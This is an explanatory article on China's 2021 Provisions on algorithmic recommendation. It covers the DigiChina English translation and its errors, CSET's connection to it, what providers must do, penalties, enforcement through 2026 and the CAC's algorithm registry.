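# China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions in English: The Translation, CSET's Part in It and How the West Read the Rules

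## The regulation and its English translation

The Provisions on algorithmic recommendation in internet information services (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定, "the Provisions") are a Chinese regulation on the software that online companies use to choose what people see. Four government bodies issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes them as a departmental rule, which ministries make themselves and which ranks below statutes. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024) counts them among the first detailed, binding rules that any country put into force on common uses of artificial intelligence, although the Provisions never use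 that term.

Many English-language readers know the Provisions through a translation that DigiChina, a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy, published in January 2022. The translation is connected to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, though the connection is easy to overstate.

### What the rules cover

A recommendation algorithm selects the items a service shows a particular user and puts them in order. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, is the usual example. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner explained that the labels Douyin attaches to a user are only a small part of how it picks videos. The exact videos the user watches, how long they watch them, which accounts they follow and which links they click matter at least as much.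 Douyin uses this record to serve a stream of videos meant to keep the user on the app.

The definition in Article 2 is a good deal wider than that. It takes in five types of algorithm, whenever a company uses them to provide information to users in mainland China:

- generation and synthesis, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video
- personalised recommendation, such as Douyin's feed
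- ranking and selection, such as a list of trending topics
- search and filtering
- dispatching and decision-making, such as the assignment of orders to delivery riders

Article 2 only names the types; the glosses here are illustrations. The list is open-ended, since it closes with "and other such algorithmic technologies". China Justice Observer's *China Strengthens Regulation of Algorithm Recommendation Services from TikTok and Other Providers* (2022) cites Meituan, a delivery platform that schedules its workers by algorithm, as an example of the last named type.

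### Where the rules came from

Work scheduling looks out of place in a regulation about feeds because the feeds came first. Sheehan traces the core of the Provisions to a dispute between the Communist Party and Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance, later the maker of TikTok, created in 2012. By 2016 Toutiao was the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao only matched people with what interested them. He thought it should not instil values and did not need an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, replied in an editorial that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

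In September 2017 the newspaper's website ran three articles in three days criticizing recommendation algorithms, with Toutiao as the main target. The complaints were about vulgar content, copyright and readers being trapped in an "information cocoon". The CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. Sheehan grants that the abuses were real, including deceptive medical advertisements, but says the party's deeper objection was that no person at Toutiao decided which stories to feature. Until then, the party had always been able to hold someone responsible for that decision. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the internet matters that needed legislation over the next five years.

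Concern about delivery riders reached the Provisions by a different route. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", into Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98 per cent of the food-delivery market. Their algorithms set delivery times so tight that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic, and some died. The investigation went viral. In July 2021 the CAC and the market regulator led seven agencies in telling the platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. The draft of the Provisions followed a month later and contained an article on work dispatch. Besides the timing, Sheehan cites advisers who had a part in the drafting and named the *Renwu* investigation and the outcry as the spark.

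### Who translated what

The CAC released the draft for public comment on 27 August 2021, and DigiChina published an English translation online the same day. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Helen Toner, Rogier Creemers and Graham Webster (2021), contains all thirty articles in English, with the Chinese underneath. Toner, who is listed first, was then CSET's director of strategy. Creemers was a senior editor at DigiChina and a lecturer in modern China studies at Leiden.

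The final text, now thirty-five articles long, became public on 4 January 2022, and DigiChina published its English translation on 10 January. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is an updated version of the August translation. Creemers made the updates and Webster wrote the introductory summary of changes, so Toner's contribution is in the August text. The credits do not divide the work further, and neither version names CSET as publisher or sponsor.

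CSET may also have made its own translation. It has an in-house translation team, whose work it labels "our original translation" in its publications list. The team was translating Chinese AI policy documents during these months. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) is its translation of a document that a Chinese state committee issued in September 2021. For *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, the team translated both a draft and the final text, and noted that the issuers had downgraded the document from "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions".

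Searches of CSET's publications found no comparable translation of the Provisions, only commentary. CSET lists an opinion piece on the rules that its research analyst Micah Musser wrote for *Lawfare*, and CSET's *China Steps Up Efforts to Ban Deepfakes* points to remarks by Toner on the fake-news ban. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, a guide to the team's translations as of December 2025, does not mention the Provisions, but this means little because the guide covers later standards. The searches do not prove that no such translation exists, but it would have been odd for CSET to redo work that its director of strategy had just helped to do at Stanford.

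CSET has a copy of the DigiChina translation in AGORA, the database of AI laws and policies run by its Emerging Technology Observatory. AGORA's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) reproduces DigiChina's text, including typing errors such as the doubled verb in Article 3 ("departments are are") and a stray second "Article 16" in the list of punishable breaches in Article 31. The last article has the correct year, 2022. DigiChina first printed 2021 and corrected it on 28 February 2022, so AGORA probably took its copy after that date.

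AGORA's archived entry lists no translator, which may be why some readers credit CSET. It also gives 1 March 2022 as the date of enactment, though that is when the Provisions took effect. AGORA's page for another Chinese document, the *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, carries a warning that the translation is unofficial and was made by a third party. The translation of the Provisions is also unofficial and by a third party.

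China Law Translate, an independent site, published another English translation on 4 January 2022, six days before DigiChina's, under the title "Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services". Longterm Wiki's *Algorithm Recommendation Provisions* preserves a copy of the page. Sheehan uses this title, which is more natural English than DigiChina's, a string of nouns that stays close to the Chinese word order. A citation that puts the China Law Translate title next to CSET's name confuses two different translations.

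### From the draft to the final text

Webster's summary lists five changes from the draft. First, the draft made the CAC the only supervisor, while the final text adds the market regulator, the police ministry and the ministry in charge of industry and information technology, and leaves "overall coordination" to the CAC. Second, a new Article 13 requires companies to have a licence to offer news and bars them from using algorithms to generate fake news. A 2019 regulation on online video and audio already had a similar rule.

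The third change removed the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from Article 10. A user tag is a label, such as an interest, that a company attaches to a user and bases recommendations on. Article 10 now forbids only tags made from unlawful or harmful keywords. The fourth change added a new Article 19, which requires companies to consider the needs of elderly users and guard them against fraud.

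Webster's fifth change is a new Article 15 against monopolistic conduct and unfair restrictions on other companies. Webster and Sheehan both see the market regulator's influence here, probably rightly, but Article 13 of the draft already banned "self-preferencing" and "improper competition" by algorithm. The final text gave competition its own article, added monopoly and the obstruction of rivals' services, and no longer mentioned self-preferencing by name. Sheehan also discusses the workers' article among the additions made between draft and final, but the draft already contained a version of it. That version covered the algorithms that set pay and referred to workers' rights and interests in general. The final text added explicit mention of the rights to be paid, to rest and to take holidays.

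Webster's list omits other changes. Article 12 had said companies "shall" vary what users see and make ranking rules more transparent. It now says they "are encouraged" to do so, and the articles on penalties no longer mention it. Users may still choose or delete their tags but may no longer revise them. The maximum fine rose from 30,000 yuan to 100,000. In August 2021, in DigiChina's collection of comments, Creemers explained that 30,000 yuan had been the ceiling for ministry-level rules since 1996 and predicted an increase because the legislature had just revised the law on administrative punishments.

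The new articles also changed the numbers of later ones. Articles 1 to 12 kept their numbers, but from Article 13 on, an article number cited in 2021 refers to a different article in the final text.

| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off recommendations; user tags | Article 15 | Article 17 |
| Minors | Article 16 | Article 18 |
| Workers under algorithmic dispatch | Article 17 | Article 20 |
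| Unreasonable price differences | Article 18 | Article 21 |

In the August comments, Creemers cites Article 17 as the rule on delivery riders, but in the final text Article 17 is the rule on switching off recommendations.

### The English against the Chinese

Toner and colleagues printed the Chinese original below the January translation as well, so anyone who reads both languages can compare them. Most of the English is accurate. In revising it, Creemers picked up some very small changes to the rules. For example, he added the word "main" because the draft required companies to publicise their "operational mechanisms" and the final text requires only the main ones. About a dozen slips remain, and a few misstate what a company has to do.

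The most serious discrepancy is in Article 9, which covers content that algorithms have generated or synthesised. Under the Chinese text, a company that finds such content without a conspicuous label (显著标识) must add one before the content may spread further. The English translation has "marked with an indicator" in both places, omitting "conspicuous". A faint watermark or hidden data in the file would therefore satisfy the English wording but not the Chinese. Chinese regulators do distinguish between watermarks and conspicuous labels. As Sheehan summarises it, the 2022 regulation on synthetic media requires a digital watermark on all generated content, and a "conspicuous label" as well on content that might mislead the public.

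The translation renders the same Chinese word as "clear" in Articles 16 and 26. Article 16 requires services to tell users that they recommend by algorithm, and Article 26 requires companies to display the number they receive when they register an algorithm with the CAC. The loss is smaller here, but the English still weakens the duty somewhat, because a notice three menus deep can be clear without being conspicuous.

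Article 20 matters more because of its origin. The Chinese text requires platforms that dispatch work to establish and improve their algorithms for order allocation (订单分配), pay, working time, and rewards and penalties (奖惩). The English translation renders order allocation as "platform sign-on and allocation" and omits penalties. Someone working from the translation alone would not learn that the article covers how a platform decides which rider gets which order, or how it docks pay for a late delivery. A reader could argue that the "etc." at the end of the English list includes penalties, but the Chinese lists them explicitly.

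The translators misread one character in Article 12. The Chinese text encourages companies to use 内容去重, the removal of duplicate content, along with "scattering", which breaks up runs of similar items. The character 重 can mean "repeat" or "weight", and the translators chose "weight", which produced "content de-weighting". That sounds like encouragement to push selected material down the rankings, but the purpose of removing duplicates is to avoid showing users the same thing repeatedly. The error misstated a duty in the August draft, where the phrase followed "shall", but not in the final version, where Article 12 only encourages these measures.

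The translation contains three more mistakes about the regulators. In the second paragraph of Article 3, the English has local internet regulators coordinating "nationwide" governance "within their administrative areas", which makes no sense. It also has departments of the State Council (China's cabinet) supervising at local level. The Chinese paragraph does not include "nationwide", and it assigns supervision to local (地方) telecommunications, police and market authorities. China Law Translate correctly has "relevant local departments". In Article 23, the English assigns the grading of companies by risk to the "national" internet regulator. That was correct for the draft, but the final Chinese text omits "national".

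The third is in the first paragraph of Article 28, where the English mentions only security assessments and omits the regulators' power of supervision and inspection (监督检查). Companies' obligations are the same in all three cases. The next paragraph of Article 28 also makes up for the omission, because its English correctly requires companies to cooperate with inspections. But a company that relied on the English version of Article 3 could be surprised by a visit from the city's market regulator.

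The remaining slips in the translation are harmless. Article 29 still forbids officials to "sell" the secrets they learn. The final Chinese text dropped that word, but selling secrets would count as illegal disclosure anyway. Article 31 lists "Article 16" twice, but the repetition doesn't replace another article number. The Chinese lists Articles 7, 8, 9 (first paragraph), 10, 14, 16, 17, 22, 24 and 26 once each, and a separate English translation by Digital Policy Alert has the same list.

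The errors in Articles 9, 12, 16, 20 and 26 all come from the August translation, which DigiChina published within a day of the Chinese text, and Creemers's revision did not correct them. The August translation also got a deadline wrong. The draft required a company closing a service to cancel its registration at least 30 working days *before* closing, but Toner and colleagues wrote "within 30 working days of ceasing services". The final rule, which the January translation renders correctly, sets the deadline at 20 working days *after* closing. The CAC had moved the deadline from before the closure to after it, but anyone comparing the two translations could conclude that it had shortened the deadline by ten days.

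## What providers must do and what users can demand

Articles 6 to 22 of the Provisions contain most of the duties of providers, the companies that use recommendation algorithms to supply information to users in mainland China. Later articles require filing and security assessments, but only for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". The other duties apply to all providers, from small shopping apps to Douyin. Article 7 requires every provider to have systems for reviewing its algorithms, protecting data, handling security incidents and countering fraud, but lets it fit its staff and technology to the scale of its service.

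### Content

Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", official phrases for material that the party approves of. Article 11 lists the places where this matters most, including front pages, hot searches, topic lists and pop-up windows, and requires a way for staff to intervene manually. This requirement goes back to the party's complaint about Toutiao, where nobody decided which stories to feature. Providers may still predict what each user will like, but they can't rely on those predictions alone to choose what appears in the most prominent places.

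Article 9 treats unlawful and harmful information differently. A provider that finds unlawful information must immediately stop transmitting it, delete it, keep records and report it to the CAC. "Harmful" (不良) information is a looser category, and Article 9 refers providers to the general rules on online content for handling it. Providers must also maintain databases of features that their systems can use to recognise both kinds. Article 13 requires a news permit, bans fake news and bars providers from carrying news by organisations outside a range that the state sets.

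Article 14 forbids fake accounts, likes, comments and reshares, and the use of algorithms to hide information or tamper with trending lists and search results. This is in tension with Article 11, which requires intervention in some of the same lists. In the Chinese, the ban on tampering is followed directly by the words for influencing online opinion or evading supervision (实施影响网络舆论或者规避监督管理行为), so it may cover only tampering with those effects. Toner and colleagues put an "or" between the two, which makes influencing opinion a separate offence. On either reading, a provider that moves official news to the top of a list is doing what Article 11 requires, while one that secretly hides criticism of a client probably breaks Article 14.

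### Addiction, prices and complaints

Article 8 requires providers to regularly review their algorithms, data and results, and bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Toner asked in 2021 how such a ban could fit with Douyin's feed, which is designed to keep people on the app. The article sets no threshold, in hours or yuan, for addiction or excessive spending.

Inspectors would also have trouble checking providers' reviews of their algorithms. Xiong Jie, a Chinese IT professional, made this point in a March 2022 essay, which CSIS, a Washington think tank unrelated to CSET, translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. If banned content is still online, Xiong argued, the provider's content review has plainly failed. But an algorithm's effects show up only statistically, over a long time and many users, so a company that skipped its algorithm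 review may look much like one that did it.

Article 18 forbids providers from pushing material to minors that could lead them to copy dangerous acts or pick up bad habits. It also requires services suited to minors, for example through a special mode (模式). The English translation has "models" instead of "mode", which readers of a text on algorithms could take to mean algorithmic models. Under Article 19, providers must consider elderly users' needs, including travel, medical care, shopping and paperwork. Article 15, on competition, protects other companies.

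Article 21 bans "unreasonably differentiated treatment" of consumers in prices and other terms based on their habits and preferences. In comments DigiChina collected in 2021, Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, described how platforms estimated how high a price each customer would tolerate, and how returning customers or owners of expensive phones could end up paying more. The Personal Information Protection Law also contains a ban, and regulators added another in January 2026 in measures on online trading platforms (Cheng, 2026, *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds*).

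Article 22 requires providers to offer an easy way to complain or appeal, with a clear procedure, a time limit and a reply. But an appeal can achieve little, as a delivery rider in Henan province found. According to *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026), an article in the business magazine *Caijing* (财经杂志), he arrived at a shop that was open but not taking delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It then rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the merchant's details. Article 22 sets no standard for judging an appeal and does not require a person to review it. It also refers to "users", and the Provisions leave open whether a rider is one.

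### Notice and the off switch

Article 16 requires a provider to tell users conspicuously that it recommends by algorithm and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner". This public description need not explain why a particular video appeared in a particular feed, and the article does not require providers to disclose source code.

Article 17 goes further. Its first sentence requires the provider to offer either an option that does not target the user's individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. The provider chooses which to offer, and users can't demand both. With the untargeted option, the app still ranks content, but by criteria that are the same for everybody, such as popularity or date. If the app has an off switch instead and the user chooses to use it, the provider must "immediately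 cease providing related services".

It is unclear what those related services (相关服务) are. They may be only the recommendations, in which case the user keeps the rest of the app. The CSIS wording, "stop providing such a service", suggests this reading. On a broader reading, a provider could close the whole app to a user who refused personalisation. That is hard to believe, since anyone can already delete an app. But the narrower reading is also difficult, because Article 2 counts ranking and search filtering as algorithmic recommendation. A provider that took this definition literally would have to stop search results and trending lists as well.

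In practice the switch seems to turn off only personalisation. The law firm Han Kun's survey of Chinese AI rules, 解, 任 and 周's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), describes the duty as offering a "turn off personalised recommendation" option, and the apps that Xiong tried in 2022 used similar words. This is in substance the untargeted option, although it is labelled as an off switch.

Xiong tested the switch on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Taobao, a shopping site. Even an IT professional looking for it needed some time to find it in several large apps. On Zhihu, the switch removed the personalised items but left little else. The "Select" page showed at most three new items a day, kept serving answers from many days before and several times had a duplicate on its first page. Nothing from Zhihu's hot list, its most visited content, ever appeared there. Xiong suspected the company of withholding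 content from the page so that users would turn personalisation back on. The essay suggested that regulators consider making apps ask permission before personalising anything, as European data protection law does for cookies.

This was one person's rough count on one app, around the time the Provisions took effect. The result may have a mundane explanation, since a page built on personal predictions has little to show without them. Either way, Article 17 sets no minimum for an untargeted feed, so a provider can comply and still make the option unattractive. No later test turned up, nor did any figures on how many people use the switch, though the platforms may have published some.

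### Tags and the Douyin example

The second paragraph of Article 17 lets users choose or delete the tags a provider uses to target them. Toner doubted that this would change much on Douyin, because tags are only a small part of what determines what appears in its feed. Suppose a user watches forty fishing videos to the end, Douyin adds the tag "fishing", and the user deletes it. Douyin still has a record of those videos and of the fishing accounts the user follows, and its algorithm can keep making predictions from that record. The feed would change much more if Douyin also ignored the record, but Article 17 mentions only tags.

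Showing users the whole record would not help most of them. Toner pointed out that TikTok already let people download all the data it held on them, as a spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and watch times. She could not see how Douyin would present such data concisely even if it wanted to.

Xiong's essay adds a technical reason. A large internet company typically holds thousands or tens of thousands of "features" on an ordinary user, from age and phone model to past purchases. Linear regression, the simplest kind of prediction, gives each feature a weight, so an engineer can see which ones mattered. Deep learning instead converts the features through many layers into new values, which often don't correspond to anything with a name. A user can delete "fishing" but cannot find or delete the combination of values that now has the same effect.

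Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports similar complaints from TikTok users outside China that negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", seems to have little effect on the feed. TikTok and Douyin are separate services, so this is only suggestive, but it fits Toner's conclusion that a Douyin user's one effective choice would probably be to turn personalisation off altogether. She found it hard to imagine many people doing so, because the recommendations are a large part of what makes the app enjoyable.

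Article 17 ends by giving users a right to an explanation. When an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests, the provider must explain it and bear liability "according to the law". The Provisions do not define a major influence, and they leave the details of liability to other laws. Closing a user's account might qualify as a major influence, but uninteresting recommendations hardly would. Toner expected the right to be hard to enforce because methods for explaining algorithms were still immature, and she compared it to Europe's long and unsettled debate over a "right to explanation" in its data protection law. A provider can always describe its system in general terms, but if the system uses deep learning, the provider may not know why it treated a particular user as it did.

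### Penalties

Under Article 31, the authorities first warn or publicly criticize the provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, about $1,500 to $15,000 at the 2021 exchange rate. For a provider of news or video feeds, the suspension would do far more harm than the fine.

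Creemers had called the draft's limit of 30,000 yuan minimal for companies with billions in turnover, and 100,000 yuan is hardly different for companies of that size. The drafters could not go higher in August 2021 because of the 1996 ceiling, though statutes and State Council regulations could set larger fines.

The fine in Article 31 also covers only some of the duties. For breaches of the others, Article 32 requires the authorities to apply whatever other laws and rules are relevant.

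| Duty | Article | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream values; prominent placement | 6, 11 | Other laws and rules |
| Algorithm review; no addictive models | 8 | Article 31 |
| Labelling of generated content | 9, first paragraph | Article 31 |
| Removing and reporting unlawful information | 9, second paragraph | Other laws and rules |
| News | 13 | Other laws and rules |
| Fake accounts; manipulated rankings | 14 | Article 31 |
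| Competition | 15 | Other laws and rules |
| Notice, off switch, tags, explanation | 16, 17 | Article 31 |
| Minors, the elderly, workers, prices | 18–21 | Other laws and rules |
| Complaints | 22 | Article 31 |

The other laws are strong in some fields, such as price discrimination, which also falls under the data protection statute. They protect workers less well. When the labour ministry proposed new rules for platform work in October 2026, it acknowledged that existing labour law was hard to apply directly to such work, as 财经杂志 reported. A platform that overworks its riders therefore faces no fine under the Provisions and may not face one under labour law.

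### Enforcement since 2024

Much of the visible enforcement has come through campaigns, in which the CAC chooses a set of problems and tells platforms to inspect and correct themselves. It ran a national campaign on platform algorithms from November 2024 to February 2025. Its targets included information cocoons, trending lists, delivery times and price discrimination.

In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices to eliminate in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, online travel and ticketing. On 3 February it held a meeting to demand that platforms act on the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). Nineteen major platforms sent representatives, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026).

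The CAC announced its first results on 8 May. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports that Meituan, JD.com, the ride-hailing company Didi, Taobao's instant shopping service and others had together introduced 63 measures. Several promised not to allocate orders by a worker's gender, age or record of taking orders. Delivery windows became more flexible, and fines for lateness largely disappeared. The platforms also committed to charging the same price for the same product under identical conditions, whatever a customer's browsing history, purchasing power or past spending. These promises are much more specific than Articles 20 and 21, though a platform could still argue about which conditions are identical.

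The CAC's count of 63 measures does not show how many riders or customers noticed a difference. The CAC complained that some platforms corrected problems selectively or waited for their competitors to act first. It threatened special inspections and penalties for serious violations. Xinhua's report does not mention any fines already imposed.

In 2025 Meituan began forcing riders offline after 12 hours of accumulated delivery time. 姜 and 甘 (2026), in *防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？*, interviewed one rider whom the platform had cut off more than 200 times in just over a year. He felt less tired than before, but he had worked long hours because he needed the money. Experts in the article wanted a more flexible way to measure fatigue, since riders who deliver more earn more.

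In November 2026 the national trade union federation announced that 18 companies had finished negotiating their rules and algorithms with workers. Meituan and Taobao's instant shopping service had dropped late fines entirely, according to a commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, 孙's *创新谈丨让外卖员们不再为算法所困* (2026). The freight platform Huolala promised to cut its overall commission to about 9 per cent. 孙 welcomed the agreements but warned that they would need monitoring to be enforceable.

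The labour ministry's October draft would make some of this binding. Companies would have to explain to workers how their algorithms work, and a person would have to review any decision to close an account or stop sending someone orders. 郭 (2026), in *让数千万人走出算法之困，新就业形态迎首部专属规章*, also notes a ban on the excessive use of fines, the clause that might have helped the rider in Henan. The CAC and its local offices would lead supervision of these algorithms. Public comment closed on 8 November.

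### The draft overhaul of the parent rules

The Provisions rest partly on an older and higher-ranking regulation, the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services (互联网信息服务管理办法), in force since 2000. On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a revised draft of those Measures for another round of comment. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the revision would expand them from 27 articles to 94 and bring in duties now spread across dozens of separate rules, including those on recommendation algorithms.

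The 2026 draft revision of the Measures on internet information services restates at least some of the duties in the Provisions. Article 26 of the draft text, released by the CAC, forbids fake accounts, false clicks and comments, and manipulation of trending lists (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026). This resembles Article 14 of the Provisions but applies to any organisation or individual, not only to providers. A new section on "intelligent information services" deals with AI and algorithms. The official summary, in 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), lists labels for AI-generated content, protection for platform workers and a ban on using algorithms to disrupt public opinion or evade supervision.

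The same section would forbid companies to force users to use intelligent information services. If that covers recommendation feeds, a provider could no longer shut users out of the whole app when they turn recommendations off, and the doubt about "related services" in Article 17 would matter much less. Tags, explanations and price discrimination do not appear in the summary, though they may be among the many details it omits from the 94 articles.

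Adopting the draft would also change the penalties. The parent Measures are an administrative regulation, so the ceiling Creemers described for fines in ministry-level rules does not apply to them. Article 31 of the Provisions already applies only where no law or administrative regulation sets its own penalty, so a larger fine in the new Measures would replace the present one for any duty that both texts cover. The draft would also create a blacklist of serious offenders, whom regulators could restrict or ban from providing internet information services, as 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) explains.

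Comments on the draft closed on 2 August. 射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues (2026) still listed it as a draft in *China Legal Update* on 27 August, and there was no sign of its adoption by early December 2026.

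## The algorithm registry

Only some providers covered by the Provisions have to file their algorithms. Filing (备案, *bei'an*) means sending the CAC a description of the service and the algorithm behind it. The CAC records the description, issues a number and puts part of the material online. English-language writers call this online collection the algorithm registry.

### Who has to file

Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The Provisions don't define the phrase, but an older CAC regulation on security assessments does. Creemers's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) gives that regulation in English. Article 2 of the regulation first lists services such as forums, microblogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streaming and mini-apps, along with "corresponding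 functions" in other services. It then adds any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could incite people to "specific activities".

A short-video feed is an easy case because short videos are on the list. Weibo's trending topics are nearly as easy, since Weibo is a microblog and a public ranking of what people are searching for and arguing about plainly bears on public opinion.

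A delivery-dispatch system is much harder to fit into the 2018 definition. It decides which rider collects which order, and nobody expresses an opinion through it. The definition is about inciting the public, which assigning orders hardly does, although one could argue that software directing a huge workforce has the capacity to mobilise people. On the wording alone, dispatch systems should probably be exempt.

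Meituan filed its dispatch algorithm anyway. It is ninth in the CAC's first published list of filings, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), and the delivery service Fengniao is twentieth. The list also includes a system that predicts when parcels will arrive and another that turns voice messages into text. The law firm Linklaters had expected mostly news and other content services. Its *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed* suggests either that companies wanted to show they were complying or that the CAC's provincial offices were reading the test broadly when companies asked for advice.

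The Guangzhou city government's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, gives some support to the second explanation. It says that any company providing online information by recommendation algorithm must file. That sentence omits the public-opinion test, though a reviewer's comment still attached to the document quotes Article 24 with the test included. A company in doubt also has good reason to file, because failure to file is punishable under Article 31 and the Provisions set no penalty for an honest but unnecessary filing.

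Chinese regulators have since used user thresholds for a similar purpose. Under the 2026 measures on AI companions, a service needs a security assessment when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, among other triggers, according to Han Kun's 2026 survey. The Provisions have no such threshold for filing. Article 23 includes the number of users only as one factor in grading providers by risk.

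### From launch to closure

Suppose a company is about to launch a short-video app. Its first deadline is for a security assessment, which is separate from the registry. Article 27 requires the assessment "according to relevant State regulations", which most naturally means the 2018 regulation. The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and must then submit a report to the local internet regulator and the police before the app goes online. The officials review the report on paper and can order a new assessment or visit the company, but the 2018 regulation doesn't require the company to wait for their approval.

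Once the app is live, the company has 10 working days to file. Under Article 24, it must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company first gets its own details approved and only then enters the algorithm and the products that use it. It also uploads a signed pledge and an account of how it meets its responsibilities for algorithm security.

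The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to decide. If the documents are complete, Article 25 requires it to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and explain why. Article 25 gives no other ground for refusal, though an official could presumably call a thin self-assessment incomplete. If the company and the regulator both use all their time, the app runs for 40 working days, about eight weeks, without a number.

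Article 26 requires the company to display that number conspicuously in the app, with a link to the published entry. Douyin's is 网信算备110108823483902220017号. Throughout the first list, the fifteenth digit matches the type of algorithm, numbered in the order in which Article 2 names the types. Douyin's is 2, for personalised recommendation, and that of Meituan's dispatch system is 5.

The company has 10 working days to update its filing if any of the information changes, and 20 working days to cancel it after closing the app.

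Under Article 33, if a company obtained its filing by hiding facts or submitting false documents, the regulator cancels the filing and issues a warning or public criticism. In serious cases it also imposes the same suspension and fine as under Article 31. The regulator also cancels the filing if a company closes its service without cancelling the filing itself, or if the authorities have shut its website or revoked its business licence for serious violations. Article 33 does not require an app to be withdrawn when its filing is cancelled, although the app would then be operating without a filing, in breach of Article 24.

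### What the public sees

The CAC published its first list on 12 August 2022. It covered 30 algorithms in some of the country's most popular apps, including Taobao, WeChat, Meituan and Douyin, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022). Twenty-four companies had filed them. Seventeen of the algorithms made personalised recommendations, four ranked items, four searched or filtered, three handled deliveries, and two generated or converted content. Linklaters noted that all served consumers and that they ran in 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini-programs.

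The list gives each algorithm's name, type, owner and products, and briefly describes its use. Douyin's algorithm recommends content based on clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, reshares and dislikes, much as Toner had described a year earlier. The same entry covers the news app Toutiao. Tencent News filed an algorithm that selects "high-quality" news and orders it by "intervention strategies" (干预策略). The description is fairly frank and fits the duty in Article 11 to let staff intervene, but it does not identify the strategies. Meituan's entry describes a system that estimates delivery times and matches orders with riders. It does not state how much time a rider gets, which was the subject of the *Renwu* investigation.

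Each algorithm also has a page in the registry, usually with six short answers under headings such as "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found these almost empty of meaningful detail. Their example is "hot search", Weibo's list of trending topics, which works like this:

*score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient*

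In an invented example, a topic with popularity scores of 100, 50 and 50 and a coefficient of 1 totals 200. Another topic, with scores of 60, 40 and 20 but a coefficient of 2, totals 240 and ranks higher. The coefficient can therefore decide the order, and Weibo does not explain in the filing how it is calculated. Outsiders cannot use the formula to check whether a topic is in its proper place or whether an employee moved it. Sheehan and Du thought that someone with no knowledge of Weibo's algorithm could more or less have guessed the formula.

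### What the regulator gets

Companies send the CAC much more than this, and the public sees none of the additional information. The registry's website had a user manual for companies, and Sheehan and Du worked out from its screenshots what the forms asked for. On one page, the provider had to name every dataset it had used to train the model, whether open-source or its own, and give the source of the data. It also had to state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. On another page, it uploaded its "Algorithm Security Self-Assessment" as a PDF.

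The manual also mentioned sections called "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism" but did not show them, so the forms may have required more information. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over source code, although some observers had assumed they did. The manual was written in 2022 for a filing system that the CAC has since replaced, and the new forms may differ.

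The title of the self-assessment is hard to translate because the Chinese word 安全 means both "security" and "safety", and the translator has to choose one. "Security" may make an English reader think of hackers and stolen data, while "safety" may suggest accidents. For Meituan's dispatch system, a security report might cover leaks of customers' addresses, while a safety report ought to cover riders running red lights. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article on the registry by Bit Wise, translates 安全 as "security" in "security self-assessment report" but as "safety" in "safety standard system".

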